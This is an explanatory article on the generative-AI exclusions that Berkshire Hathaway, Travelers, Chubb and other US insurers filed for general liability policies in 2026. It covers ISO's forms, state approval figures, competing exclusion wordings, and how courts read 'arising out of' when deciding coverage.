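# What the AI exclusions filed by Berkshire Hathaway, Travelers and other US insurers in 2026 remove from general liability coverage

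## What does a general liability policy cover, and how can an endorsement take cover away?

A commercial general liability (CGL) policy is the standard contract that insures US businesses against claims from outsiders, such as a customer who falls on the stairs or a competitor who sues over an advertisement. The insurer pays damages up to a set limit and also pays for the lawyers. In 2025 and early 2026, units of Berkshire Hathaway, Travelers, Chubb and other insurers asked state regulators to let them add artificial intelligence exclusions to these policies. A CGL policy covers less than the word "general" suggests, which limits how much an exclusion can take away.

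Buyers of general liability cover range from factories to clubs. AmGUARD Insurance Company, one of Berkshire Hathaway's GUARD companies, sold the City of Kirkland, Washington, a year's cover for its neighbourhood associations for $4,153 (*Common Policy Declarations*, 2024). Travelers insured a Kentucky water district through its subsidiary Charter Oak Fire (Travelers, 2021). These contracts show the ordinary cover that two of the filing groups have sold.

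Many firms buy general liability insurance because someone they do business with requires it. When a roofer drops a slate on a passer-by, the passer-by may well sue the building's owner too, and a judgment against an uninsured roofer may be worth nothing. Owners therefore require insurance in the contract, and often demand to be covered by the roofer's own policy as an "additional insured". The Insurance Services Office's standard form *Additional Insured* (2012) covers the owner for injury caused in whole or in part by the contractor's acts or omissions. Its *Primary and Noncontributory Other Insurance Condition* (2012) makes the contractor's insurer pay first, without seeking a contribution from the owner's own insurer. Landlords have the same worry about tenants. Under the Travelers form, a landlord becomes an insured once the tenant has agreed to it in a written contract, though only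 for liability connected with the leased premises. An additional insured takes the policy as it stands, so an exclusion in the roofer's policy also limits the owner's cover under it.

### What the insurer agrees to pay for

Coverage A applies to bodily injury and property damage. Bodily injury means injury, sickness or disease, including death. Property damage means physical injury to tangible property, or the loss of use of undamaged tangible property, such as a shop whose entrance is blocked by a collapsed crane. Electronic data does not count as tangible property, which matters when software causes the damage. The harm must come from an "occurrence", which *The CG 00 01 Form Decoded* (2020), a set of training slides from the insurer Argo Group, summarizes as "an accident". The full definition also includes repeated exposure to the same harmful conditions.

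The harm must also happen during the policy period. Under this standard version of the policy, the date of the lawsuit does not matter. If a firm's product injured someone in 2025, the firm can claim under its 2025 policy even if the victim sues in 2027, and an exclusion the insurer added at the 2026 renewal does not affect coverage for that injury.

Coverage A includes products and completed operations coverage, which applies to injury or damage that occurs away from the firm's premises and arises from goods it has handed over or work it has finished. If a heater burns down the buyer's house, the maker's insurer pays for the house but not the heater, because a standard exclusion removes damage to the insured's own product. This coverage usually has its own annual limit, and insurers also sell it as a separate policy part.

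Coverage B, for "personal and advertising injury", applies only to a fixed list of wrongs, which the policy calls offences. It does not require an accident, but the insured must have committed the offence in the course of its business and during the policy period. The national standard form, which AmGUARD Insurance Company used, lists seven offences. Travelers starts from the same text but has rewritten the list.

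| Offence in the standard form | Travelers form |
|---|---|
| False arrest, detention or imprisonment | Same |
| Malicious prosecution | Same |
| Wrongful eviction or entry, or invasion of a person's right to occupy a home or other premises, by or for the owner or landlord | Same in substance |
| Publishing material that slanders or libels a person or organization, or disparages its goods or services | Same, but only where the claimant is the one who claims to be the victim |
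| Publishing material that violates a person's right of privacy | Narrower: using a person's name, voice, photograph or likeness, or placing the person in a false light |
| Using another's advertising idea in the insured's advertisement | Absent |
| Infringing another's copyright, trade dress (the distinctive look of a product) or slogan in the insured's advertisement | Copyright, slogan, or the title of a literary or artistic work; no trade dress |

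The last two rows apply only to advertisements, meaning notices to the public or part of the market that aim to attract customers or supporters. A firm that copies a photograph into its product manual has not committed a listed offence, even if the copying infringes copyright. The differences between the columns also matter. For example, a claim that a firm published someone's true but private medical history fits the standard privacy offence but does not obviously fit the Travelers one.

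Limits cap what the insurer pays. Kirkland's limits are $1 million for any one occurrence and $3 million for the year. The Kentucky water district's were $1 million and $2 million, with a further $2 million for products and completed operations. If an insured with a $1 million occurrence limit owes $1.4 million after a single gas explosion, it has to cover the other $400,000.

Under both forms, the insurer must also defend the insured against any lawsuit that seeks damages of the kind the policy covers, and what it spends on the defence does not reduce the policy's limits. This duty ends only when the insurer has used up the limit paying judgments, settlements or medical expenses. US courts generally decide whether the insurer must defend a lawsuit by comparing the complaint with the policy and asking whether any part of the case might be covered, so even a baseless lawsuit can qualify for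 a defence. For a small firm facing a weak claim, the defence may be the most valuable part of the policy, and an exclusion that applies to the whole claim removes the duty to provide it.

The policyholder may also have to repay the cost of its defence. A Washington endorsement on the Kirkland policy lets AmGUARD Insurance Company reclaim defence costs if it later determines that the policy covered none of the claims, but only costs incurred after a written warning.

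### How to test a claim

A policy covers a claim if the claim falls within the grant of cover and no exclusion applies. To fall within the grant, the lawsuit must seek damages for bodily injury or property damage from an accident, or for one of the listed offences. The exclusions matter only if the claim meets that requirement. In court, the policyholder generally has to prove that the claim falls within the grant, while the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies.

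An exclusion can therefore remove only what the insurer granted. Similarly, a carve-back, which is an exception inside an exclusion, restores only what that exclusion removed. It creates no new cover and does not override any other exclusion. For example, Kirkland's policy excludes injury from pollution but carves back, among other things, injury inside a building from the fumes of its own heating system.

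Most purely financial losses fall outside a general liability policy's coverage even before any exclusion applies. Suppose a consultant's forecast is badly wrong and the client loses $2 million on stock it cannot sell. Nobody is hurt, nothing tangible is broken or out of use, and bad forecasting is not on the Coverage B list. The consultant's general liability insurer owes nothing, whether a person or a machine made the forecast, so an AI exclusion would not change the outcome.

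A general liability policy can cover financial loss without bodily injury or physical damage in two ways. First, some Coverage B offences mainly cause financial harm, such as when a false statement about a rival's goods costs the rival sales. Second, loss of use of undamaged property counts as property damage, although a standard exclusion removes much of that cover when the cause is a defect in the insured's product or work, or the insured's failure to perform a contract. Separate policies exist for other financial losses: errors and omissions cover for professional mistakes, directors and officers cover for claims against management, and policies for employment disputes and data breaches. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a guide for policyholders from the law firm Fenwick, similarly sorts AI claims by their legal nature rather than by the technology involved.

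### How an endorsement changes the policy

An endorsement is a form that the insurer attaches to a policy to change its terms. Under both the Kirkland and the Kentucky contracts, only an endorsement can change the terms. Kirkland's schedule lists more than a dozen exclusions added this way, on subjects from asbestos to counselling. One has a blank for the services to exclude, filled in with "All Professional Services", which removes cover for that whole class of claims.

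Another endorsement on the same policy removes cover for injury arising from access to, or disclosure of, confidential or personal information. The sixteen-page main form still lists violation of privacy as an offence, so someone who read only that form would overestimate the cover. Travelers puts a similar exclusion in the body of its form, so a policy without such an endorsement may still exclude this injury. Endorsements can also add cover. One attached to the Kirkland policy extends bodily injury to include mental anguish that results from it, and the endorsement's summary lists discrimination among the additions to Coverage B.

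Much of this wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, which drafts standard forms for insurers to use. The Kirkland policy and a specimen policy from Philadelphia Insurance, an unrelated company, both use the April 2013 edition of ISO's *Commercial General Liability Coverage Form* (2012), numbered CG 00 01. Because insurers share wording, a court's reading of one insurer's policy is useful evidence about another's, and a new ISO endorsement can spread quickly. Fenwick notes that ISO introduced one for generative AI in January 2026. Each insurer decides whether to adopt such an endorsement and which customers get it.

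Larger firms buy further layers of cover. An excess policy pays once a claim has exhausted the limit of the policy beneath it, usually on the same terms. An umbrella policy also sits above another policy, but its terms are sometimes wider, so it may pay for claims that the lower policy does not cover at all. If the general liability policy has an AI exclusion, a higher policy that follows its terms will normally take on the exclusion, while an umbrella policy with its own wording may or may not contain one. Insurers can also use a single endorsement for both general liability and umbrella cover, as with the nuclear energy exclusion on the Kirkland policy.

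### What it means for a state to approve a form

In the United States, insurance is regulated mainly by the states, and most of them require insurers to file their policy wording with the insurance department. *Form Filing Methods for Property/Casualty* (2024), a chart from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association, lists several filing systems. In a prior-approval state, an insurer may not use a form until the department has approved it. In a file-and-use state, the insurer must file the form before using it but does not need specific approval, and the department may disapprove it later. A few states have use-and-file rules, which allow the insurer to file a form after first using it.

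Connecticut is a prior-approval state. Maryland is file-and-use, with a wait of 30 working days. Florida lets insurers choose between the two systems for commercial policies, and asks those that choose file-and-use for a notarized certificate that the form complies with the law. Many prior-approval laws contain a "deemer", which counts a form as approved if the department has not rejected it within a set number of days, so approval doesn't necessarily mean that an official read and accepted the wording.

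The filing record is also incomplete. According to the NAIC chart, South Dakota exempts commercial forms from filing, Massachusetts exempts insurance for business operations, and several other states waive filing or prior approval for large commercial buyers. Policies in these states may therefore contain an AI exclusion even if a search finds none on file. A filing permits an insurer to use a form but does not add it to any policy, and overlooking this is the easier mistake to make. A business finds out whether it has the exclusion by reading its own schedule of endorsements.

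### Silent AI

Neither the Kirkland policy nor the Kentucky one lists an AI form among its endorsements. Insurers and their lawyers use the term "silent AI" for cover for AI losses that exists only because the policy does not mention AI. Fenwick compares it with the earlier period of "silent cyber", when traditional policies might pay for hacking losses their drafters had not considered, before insurers wrote exclusions and sold separate cyber policies.

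Some lawyers who represent policyholders dislike the phrase. Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025), in *AI Risk*, argue that AI is "just another cause of loss", so the insurer should pay if the policy covers that type of injury and no exclusion names the cause. Their example is a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, in which the plaintiffs allege that its product exposed young users to risks including self-harm and suicide. They say that, apart from its novelty, this is an ordinary claim about a defective product.

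The wording of a general liability policy largely supports the view that it covers harm involving AI even if it never mentions AI. Coverage A depends on whether an accident caused bodily injury or property damage, and it doesn't limit cover to a list of approved causes. A warehouse robot that crushes a visitor's foot is therefore treated the same way as a forklift that does so. Similarly, a libelous statement is still libel if a language model drafted it instead of an employee.

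A policy without an AI exclusion does not guarantee cover for an AI claim, because the policy's other exclusions still apply and some may fit the claim rather well. Levine and colleagues point to the exclusion for injury that the insured expected or intended. If a company's own testing had predicted the harm, its insurer could rely on that exclusion to deny the claim.

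## What did Berkshire Hathaway, Travelers and the others file, and what did the states approve?

By late April 2026, according to press reports, states had approved most of the requests from units of Berkshire Hathaway, Travelers and Chubb to exclude AI-related damages from general liability policies. The reports do not quote the filed wording, so it is unclear how much cover these exclusions could remove, although ISO's definition of generative AI and parts of one rival insurer's exclusion are public.

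### How the filings came about

The filings began with six forms that ISO published in July 2025 to exclude generative AI, broadly the kind that produces text, images or code. Insurers started filing them with the states a month later, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Three of the forms are general liability endorsements, which Verisk described for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). CG 40 47 removes cover for harm arising out of generative AI under both Coverage A and Coverage B. CG 40 48 removes it under Coverage B only, and CG 35 08 applies to the separate policy part for products and completed operations.

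All three are optional, and insurers could attach them to policies from January 2026. Verisk expected insurers to adopt them quickly, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big “I”, the US association of independent insurance agents.

Insurers can also file their own wording, and at least one had done so before ISO's forms took effect. On November 23, 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude liabilities connected with AI tools such as chatbots and agents. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*, a summary of that report, mentions an AIG filing in Illinois but does not mention Berkshire, Travelers or Chubb.

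Those three drew wide attention on April 23, 2026, when the technology news site The Information published an exclusive about the approvals. The exclusive found, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the three insurers' requests, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland. The exclusions had begun to take effect as early as January.

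The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, describes the 80% figure slightly differently in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. It says the requests came from "subsidiaries of large insurers" and concerned "corporate insurance policies", a wider class than general liability. The percentage may therefore include other insurers and other kinds of policy. Neither account gives the number of requests, so 80% could mean a few dozen approvals or many hundreds.

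Florida, Connecticut and Maryland may have approved the most requests because they received the most, rather than because they are the most lenient. In a file-and-use state such as Maryland, approval may show only that the department did not object, so it can mean less than approval in a prior-approval state such as Connecticut.

### Whose wording the insurers filed

Berkshire Hathaway sells insurance through many separate companies. The Nebraska Department of Insurance's examination report on one of them, Berkshire Hathaway Specialty Insurance, lists more than a dozen affiliates, including National Fire & Marine, Berkshire Hathaway Homestate and National Indemnity. The group also owns USLI and the GUARD companies, one of which insured Kirkland's neighbourhood associations. Travelers sells through Travelers Indemnity, Charter Oak Fire and Northfield, among others. In states that require filing,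 a company can attach only forms filed for that company. A business insured by Charter Oak therefore needs to know what Charter Oak filed, because an exclusion reported as filed by "Travelers" may have been filed for a different company in the group.

PYMNTS and CSIS do not name the subsidiaries that filed or quote their forms. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the wording most specifically, reporting that Berkshire, Travelers, Chubb, AIG and Berkley had each filed by April to adopt "the ISO forms or proprietary equivalents". That phrase does not show which of them used ISO's text. *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve* (The Intelligence Council, 2026) reports that AIG, Great American, Hamilton and Philadelphia Indemnity filed their own exclusions. CSIS also lists Fairfax Financial and Tokio Marine, Philadelphia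 Indemnity's parent, among the groups that filed.

| Insurer | Whose wording | Type of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Berkshire Hathaway units | ISO's or their own; reports do not quote it | General liability |
| Travelers units | ISO's or their own; reports do not quote it | General liability |
| Chubb units | ISO's or their own; reports do not quote it | General liability |
| AIG | Its own, according to The Intelligence Council | Reports do not specify |
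| Great American | Its own, according to The Intelligence Council | Reports do not specify |
| Hamilton | Its own, according to The Intelligence Council | Reports do not specify |
| Philadelphia Indemnity | Its own, according to The Intelligence Council | Reports do not specify |
| W. R. Berkley (form PC 51380) | Its own; reports describe its terms | Directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability |

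AmGUARD, the Berkshire GUARD company that insured Kirkland, plausibly adopted CG 40 47 unchanged, because its Kirkland policy used ISO's main form. It is harder to guess whether Travelers did the same. Travelers has rewritten ISO's list of Coverage B offences, so it may well have rewritten the AI exclusion too.

Insuraviews, a company that collects insurers' filings from every state, found that the definitions of generative AI in filings from early 2026 generally matched ISO's, but that a growing number of insurers were writing their own. It presented these findings in a webinar, which Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* summarizes. This suggests that insurers commonly used ISO's text, but it doesn't establish whether any particular insurer did.

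A policyholder can usually tell from the form number whether ISO or the insurer wrote an exclusion. ISO's forms are CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08, with the edition date 01 26. The letters "CG" alone aren't enough to identify an ISO form, because Travelers also uses them on its own forms. Many states let the public search filings online, so a policyholder may be able to read the wording before it appears in a policy.

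That search would miss some policies. National Fire & Marine and Northfield do much of their business in surplus lines, a market for risks that ordinary insurers are reluctant to take. States generally don't require surplus lines insurers to file their forms, so either company could be using an AI exclusion that isn't in any state's records.

### Berkley's form is not Berkshire's

Form PC 51380 belongs to the insurance group W. R. Berkley, as The Intelligence Council correctly states. Some summaries attribute it to Berkshire Hathaway, an unrelated company with a similar name. The form is an absolute AI exclusion, which bars claims arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI, generative or not.

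The mix-up makes Berkshire's exclusions look broader than the evidence supports and puts the form in the wrong kind of policy. Insurance Journal reports that Berkley introduced its absolute exclusion in 2025 for directors and officers insurance, errors and omissions insurance, and fiduciary liability insurance, which covers claims over the management of employee benefit plans. None of these is general liability insurance. If a customer trips over a delivery robot in a shop, PC 51380 does not affect the shop's general liability claim, whichever company issued the policy.

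Rosanes lists Berkley among the insurers that filed ISO's forms or equivalents, so Berkley may also have a general liability exclusion, in a separate form.

### How many requests the states approved

Insuraviews' approval figure is about half of The Information's. The company analyzed more than 40,000 forms of all kinds that insurers filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026, and The Information's article appeared two days later. According to Big “I”, the presenters reported an approval rate of over 41% for generative AI exclusions and a disapproval rate of less than 1%.

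The two sets of figures can both be right. More than half of the filings Insuraviews counted had been neither approved nor disapproved. The most likely explanation is that many were still pending, though this is an inference. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, reviewed the state records and found that monthly filings peaked at 413 in February. Many of the filings in Insuraviews' sample were therefore probably less than three months old when the sample closed. Others may have come from states where insurers can use a form without prior approval, in which case there might never be an approval to record.

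The Information may also have counted different requests. Its figure appears to cover large insurers and may include filings from 2025, which regulators had more time to consider.

Insuraviews' figures imply that regulators approved about 98% of the filings they had decided. The Information reported that states approved more than 80% of requests, but some or most of the rest may have been awaiting a decision rather than refused.

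One of the presenters argued that regulators see these exclusions as "a standard risk management tool", since new kinds of form normally meet much more resistance. The low refusal rate is some evidence for this, but it probably understates how often regulators objected. A department that dislikes a form will often send the insurer questions or objections first, and the insurer can then amend the wording or withdraw the filing, neither of which counts as a disapproval. In states with a deemer provision, a form can also be approved because the department didn't act on it in time.

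When regulators did reject AI exclusions, the presenters said, they gave four kinds of reason:

- The exclusion was too broad.
- It did not define generative AI, or defined it inadequately. Courts normally give an undefined term its dictionary or everyday meaning, so such an exclusion might apply to far more software than the insurer had priced for, or to less.
- It said that the insurer had no duty to defend, which regulators often regarded as overreach.
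- It conflicted with a new state law on AI.

The summary does not link these objections to particular states or insurers, so it is unclear from them whether any regulator turned down Berkshire or Travelers. The number of rejections was probably small. Even by the end of July, when Trades Coverage had found 4,078 records of AI exclusions, a 1% refusal rate would have meant only about 40 rejections.

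### Exclusions in umbrella and excess policies

About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that insurers filed were for umbrella and excess policies, according to Insuraviews. Such an exclusion can leave a business with less protection even if its general liability policy has none. Suppose a contractor has a $1 million general liability policy with no AI exclusion and a $5 million umbrella policy with one. A staircase that the contractor designed with a generative AI tool collapses and hurts a visitor, and a court awards the visitor $3 million. If the exclusion applies, the general liability insurer pays $1 million and the contractor owes the other $2 million.

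An excess insurer has good reason to want its own AI exclusion, because without one it will normally have to cover AI claims whenever the general liability insurer below it does.

The presenters took the 40% figure to mean that insurers were protecting the upper layers first, and predicted that the exclusions would soon spread to the general liability policies below. The figure is weak evidence for this, because umbrella and excess policies also account for about 40% of exclusions on all subjects (5,498 of 13,858) in an Insuraviews table that Big "I" reproduces. AI exclusions therefore seem to be about as concentrated in the upper layers as exclusions in general.

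The same table lists 2,389 exclusions for general liability policies, on all subjects and not just AI. It is a coincidence that this total is close to the 2,369 AI exclusion records that Trades Coverage found in force.

### Why a filed form may never be used

Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" and gives several reasons insurers file forms they have no immediate plans to use. They may file a batch of exclusions to prepare for new risks, then attach them only to high-risk accounts. They may also file early because some states take longer to review forms, and an insurer that wants to introduce a form nationally needs to begin the review sooner in those states.

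AIG is the clearest example of an insurer filing AI exclusions without intending to use them soon. In its Illinois filing, the company called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" and said that events leading to claims would "likely increase over time". But in November 2025 it told the Financial Times that it "has no plans to implement" the exclusions "at this time", according to PYMNTS, which leaves it free to use them later.

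Competition may deter other insurers from adding AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make a policy less attractive when nearly every business uses AI. Some insurers might prefer to keep covering AI and charge more for it. McMullin still expected "rapid adoption of some version of an AI exclusion in most lines of coverage".

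### How many exclusions are in force

The latest count, by Trades Coverage, runs through July 31, 2026. Rosanes reports that it found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions across 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 of them were already in force. About 97% of the 4,078 concerned types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly buy, including umbrella and excess, package, businessowners, and errors and omissions policies as well as general liability.

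These numbers count filing records, and "in force" means that the insurer may now use the form in that state. An insurer that files CG 40 47 in 40 states but never attaches it to a policy could add 40 records to the count without affecting any customer. An exclusion attached to 20,000 policies in one state might add only one record.

According to the headline of Rosanes's September article, ISO's exclusion is "already on thousands of CGL policies". That may be true, but the article's figure is the same 2,369 records, which can't establish it. The records also include other types of policy and may include exclusions that insurers wrote themselves.

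CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, but seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the generative AI filings in Insuraviews' data. Liberty Mutual and AXA alone accounted for almost 28%. Big “I” names Travelers and Berkshire among the top filers, but its ranking seems to cover forms on all subjects, so it doesn't show how many AI exclusions either group filed.

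Nobody appears to have published a count of the policies that contain an AI exclusion. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write ISO's endorsements, did not know how many insurers were adopting them when Insurance Journal asked in July 2026. McMullin said it might not become clear how widely they were used until renewals came in. Most general liability policies last a year, so nearly all of those in place when ISO's forms became available will have come up for renewal by January 2027. In December 2026, *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) still described insurers as deciding how much AI risk to keep and how much to exclude.

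## What do the exclusions say, and how close must the link to AI be?

ISO's AI exclusions remove coverage for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, and they set no minimum for how much the AI must have contributed. Courts in many states read that phrase broadly in other exclusions, so a fairly loose link may be enough. The insurer still has to prove the link. When only part of a lawsuit concerns AI, the insurer will usually have to defend the whole suit.

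### What ISO's three forms exclude

The trade publication PropertyCasualty360 printed all three forms with a short analysis. Each form defines generative AI and has a one-sentence exclusion. CG 40 47 includes that sentence twice, once for Coverage A and once for Coverage B. CG 40 48, published as ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), is one page long.

| Form | Part of the policy it changes | What it bars, if it arises out of generative AI |
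|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Coverages A and B of the general liability policy | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | The separate products and completed operations part | Bodily injury and property damage |

Coverage can depend heavily on which form an insurer picks. If a hardware shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a ladder will bear 300 pounds and the ladder collapses, CG 40 48 does not remove the shop's cover for the customer's injuries, but CG 40 47 probably does. According to Big “I”, some insurers apply their exclusion to all of general liability and others concentrate on Coverage B.

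ISO wrote CG 35 08 for firms that buy products cover as a separate part, and it does not change the products cover inside an ordinary general liability policy. A toaster maker with an ordinary policy would instead lose cover for AI-related injuries through CG 40 47.

### What the forms leave out

ISO's AI exclusion applies to injury arising out of a generative AI system, regardless of who owned, used or sold the system. Many liability exclusions are instead tied to some kind of conduct. The standard form's vehicle exclusion, for example, applies only to injury arising out of the ownership, maintenance or use of a vehicle that an insured owns, operates, rents or borrows.

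The forms therefore don't distinguish between the insured's AI and anyone else's. The law firm Lathrop GPM reads them as applying whether a business developed its tool or got it from a third party. The Insuraviews presenters noticed the same in the definitions insurers filed in early 2026 and predicted a "broad sweep" when claims come in.

The exclusions could also apply when a supplier used AI. Suppose a wholesaler sells shelving whose manufacturer wrote the assembly instructions with a chatbot, and an error in them makes the shelves fall on a customer. On the wording alone, the wholesaler's insurer could rely on the exclusion even though the wholesaler did not use the chatbot. It would not matter if the wholesaler was unaware that the manufacturer had used one, because the forms do not require the insured to have known.

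The forms also make no exception for output that a person checked. If the manufacturer's engineer approved the instructions, the engineer's carelessness is one cause of the accident, but the error still came from the AI. The wholesaler would have a stronger argument if it could show that the engineer introduced the mistake while rewriting the instructions, because the AI draft might then have had nothing to do with the injury.

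The forms also contain no carve-backs, so they don't restore cover for incidental AI use, such as an employee tidying up an email with a writing assistant, or for physical injuries. This may change, as the Insuraviews presenters expect some insurers to use blanket exclusions and others to include carve-backs for AI use that the customer has disclosed and the insurer can audit.

In the same set of new forms, ISO's exclusions for assault and human trafficking apply to acts "committed by anyone" and separately exclude negligence in hiring, training, supervising or monitoring the wrongdoer. The AI forms contain no such language. A policyholder could argue that ISO left it out deliberately, and that a claim for failing to supervise an AI tool is therefore still covered.

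This argument is probably weak when the dispute is about whose AI it was, because if a clause names no user, there is no obvious reason to apply it to some users and not others. The argument is somewhat stronger for negligent supervision, but courts have often applied exclusions to negligence claims based on the phrase "arising out of", so an insurer may not need the extra wording.

### How insurers' own exclusions compare

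W. R. Berkley's PC 51380 is the best-documented exclusion that an insurer wrote for itself. *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, a 2025 National Law Review article by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, reproduces it in full. It excludes coverage for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" anyone's actual or alleged use of AI.

Berkley then added a long list of examples. The exclusion applies to products and services that incorporate AI, promises made by a chatbot, and poor training or policies on AI. It also applies to a company's statements about AI, breaches of AI laws, and demands that the company investigate AI risks. Another item is the failure to detect content that someone else made with AI, so the exclusion could apply even if the company used no AI itself. For example, a finance department might send money to a fraudster who used AI to imitate the chief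 executive's voice, and shareholders might then sue the directors.

PC 51380 amends directors and officers, employment practices and fiduciary liability cover, but Hunton and Insurance Journal both list errors and omissions instead of employment practices.

Hamilton Insurance Group has used different wording, which excludes claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI, as well as those based on or arising out of its use. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, an April 2026 Policyholder Pulse article by lawyers who represent policyholders, quotes the exclusion but does not identify the type of policy it comes from.

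In *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, Dubose and Van Houten (2026) quote a clause that uses the same phrase but applies only to generative AI use "by the insured". They do not name the insurer, but their firm, Haynes Boone, says the clause comes from an actual policy. The clause refers to a "wrongful act", a term from professional and management liability insurance, so it was probably not written for general liability.

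| Exclusion | Required link to AI | Whose AI | Type of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | "arising out of" | Not specified | General liability |
| Berkley PC 51380 | "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" | Any person or entity | Directors and officers, employment practices, fiduciary |
| Hamilton | "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" | Reports do not quote this part | Reports do not specify |
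| Clause quoted by Dubose and Van Houten | "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" | The insured | Probably professional or management liability |

"In any way involving" requires the loosest link to AI of any wording in the table, because something can be involved in an event without causing it. But the clause that Dubose and Van Houten quote is narrower than ISO's in another respect, because a wholesaler with that clause in its policy could argue that only the manufacturer used the chatbot.

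The exclusions also differ in what they remove. ISO's forms exclude injury and damage, so a court can apply them to one injury at a time. The clause that Dubose and Van Houten quote excludes any "claim" and any "defense costs", so the insurer can argue for refusing to cover a whole lawsuit because part of it involves AI.

Reports on the filings by AIG, Great American and Philadelphia Indemnity do not quote their exclusions. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, for instance, gives the insurers' reasons for filing and describes Berkley's proposal as applying to AI "in any form", but does not quote any clause. The three insurers may have used ISO's single phrase or wording closer to Hamilton's, and the difference could determine whether a claim with only a remote link to AI is covered.

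### What "arising out of" means in court

Courts have interpreted "arising out of" for decades, because insurers use it in exclusions on many subjects. Tugander and Mann (2025), in *August 2025 Insurance Update*, write that courts read the phrase broadly and often apply a "but for" test. Under that test, an injury arises out of something if the injury would not have happened without that thing, even if it was not the main or last cause.

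Three decisions in Tugander and Mann's update show how broadly courts can apply exclusions. A Texas court applied an assault exclusion to a negligence claim over a shooting at a rave. A Georgia court applied a firearms exclusion to claims that a bar had provided poor security before a gunfight inside it. In Louisiana, an exclusion for bodily injury defeated a claim over a falling tree. Tugander and Mann conclude that an exclusion may apply even if the insured did not commit the excluded act. The Georgia bar had not fired a gun, but the injuries it was sued over would not have happened without the gunfire.

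An insurer could apply the same reasoning to AI. If a customer accuses the wholesaler of failing to check the shelving instructions, the alleged fault is ordinary carelessness. The insurer would reply that without the chatbot's error, there would have been nothing to catch.

Florida's Supreme Court explained the broad reading in *Taurus Holdings v. United States Fidelity and Guaranty* (2005), where the exclusion, like the AI exclusions, named a thing rather than an act. Cities had sued a gun maker over the costs of gun violence, and the gun maker's insurance policies excluded injury arising out of its products. The court found "arising out of" unambiguous. It held that the phrase requires some causal connection and more than coincidence, but not proximate cause, the closer link normally needed to hold someone liable. The court therefore applied the exclusion.

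South Carolina requires a closer link. Its Supreme Court held in *McPherson v. Michigan Mutual Insurance* (1993) that "arising out of" means "caused by" in an exclusion. This follows the general rule that courts read grants of cover broadly and exclusions narrowly, since the insurer wrote the policy and could have been clearer.

Florida and most other states accept that general rule too, but they reach a different result because a court usually favours the policyholder only where the wording is ambiguous. If earlier decisions have given "arising out of" a settled broad meaning, the court finds no ambiguity to resolve. A policyholder in such a state may therefore do better to dispute whether the software was "generative artificial intelligence", because no court has settled what that term means.

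If the hardware shop's chatbot overstates how much weight a ladder can hold and a customer falls, the injury arises out of generative AI under either test. The tests could give different results if the manager used a chatbot to draw up the staff rota, the rota left nobody free to mop up a spill, and a customer slipped. A court that applies a "but for" test might well find that this injury also arose out of generative AI, while a South Carolina court would probably say that the wet floor caused the fall.

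Finally, suppose that AI wrote the advertisement that brought the customer into the shop. Without the advertisement, the customer would not have slipped. A court is very unlikely to apply the exclusion here, and it could cite the Florida court's requirement of more than coincidence. But a policyholder cannot be sure at what point between the rota and the advertisement a court would stop applying the exclusion. Even Chubb, whose units filed AI exclusions, advises brokers to ask whether exclusions apply when AI is only part of the cause.

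The insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, and the use of AI is harder to prove than a gunshot. The insurer may need the prompts, drafts and logs to show that anyone used generative AI, and the business may not have kept them. It may also have to show what would have happened without the AI. If the shelving instructions had contained the same error in 2019, when a person wrote them, the insurer would struggle to show that the chatbot made any difference.

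Rosanes describes an example where this would be especially difficult, taken from a white paper by the law firm Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI, which sells an AI tool for investigating accidents. A business uses AI to investigate a workplace incident, and the output contributes to a later injury to a worker. Rosanes writes that under CG 40 47 the trigger is "the connection to AI".

If the AI overlooked a broken machine guard, the insurer would have to argue that a human investigator would have found it, because otherwise the injury would have happened even without the AI. The exclusion also matters in this example only if the worker is someone else's employee, such as a contractor's, because the standard general liability policy already excludes injuries to the insured's own employees.

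### When only part of a lawsuit concerns AI

Policyholder Pulse lists "mixed" lawsuits among the cases in which courts have found coverage despite a broad exclusion. In most states, if the policy might cover even one claim in a lawsuit, the insurer must defend the whole lawsuit.

Suppose a gym has a general liability policy with CG 40 47 attached. A member files one lawsuit alleging that she injured her back lifting too much weight under an exercise plan written by the gym's chatbot, and that a month later she tripped over a loose mat and broke her wrist. The exclusion probably applies to the back injury. It does not apply to the wrist injury, so the insurer must provide lawyers for both claims.

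Suppose the defence costs $120,000, and the jury awards $300,000 for the back and $80,000 for the wrist. The insurer pays for the defence and the wrist damages, $200,000 in all, and the gym pays the other $300,000. If the member had sued only over her back, the gym would probably have had to pay for its own lawyers as well as the damages.

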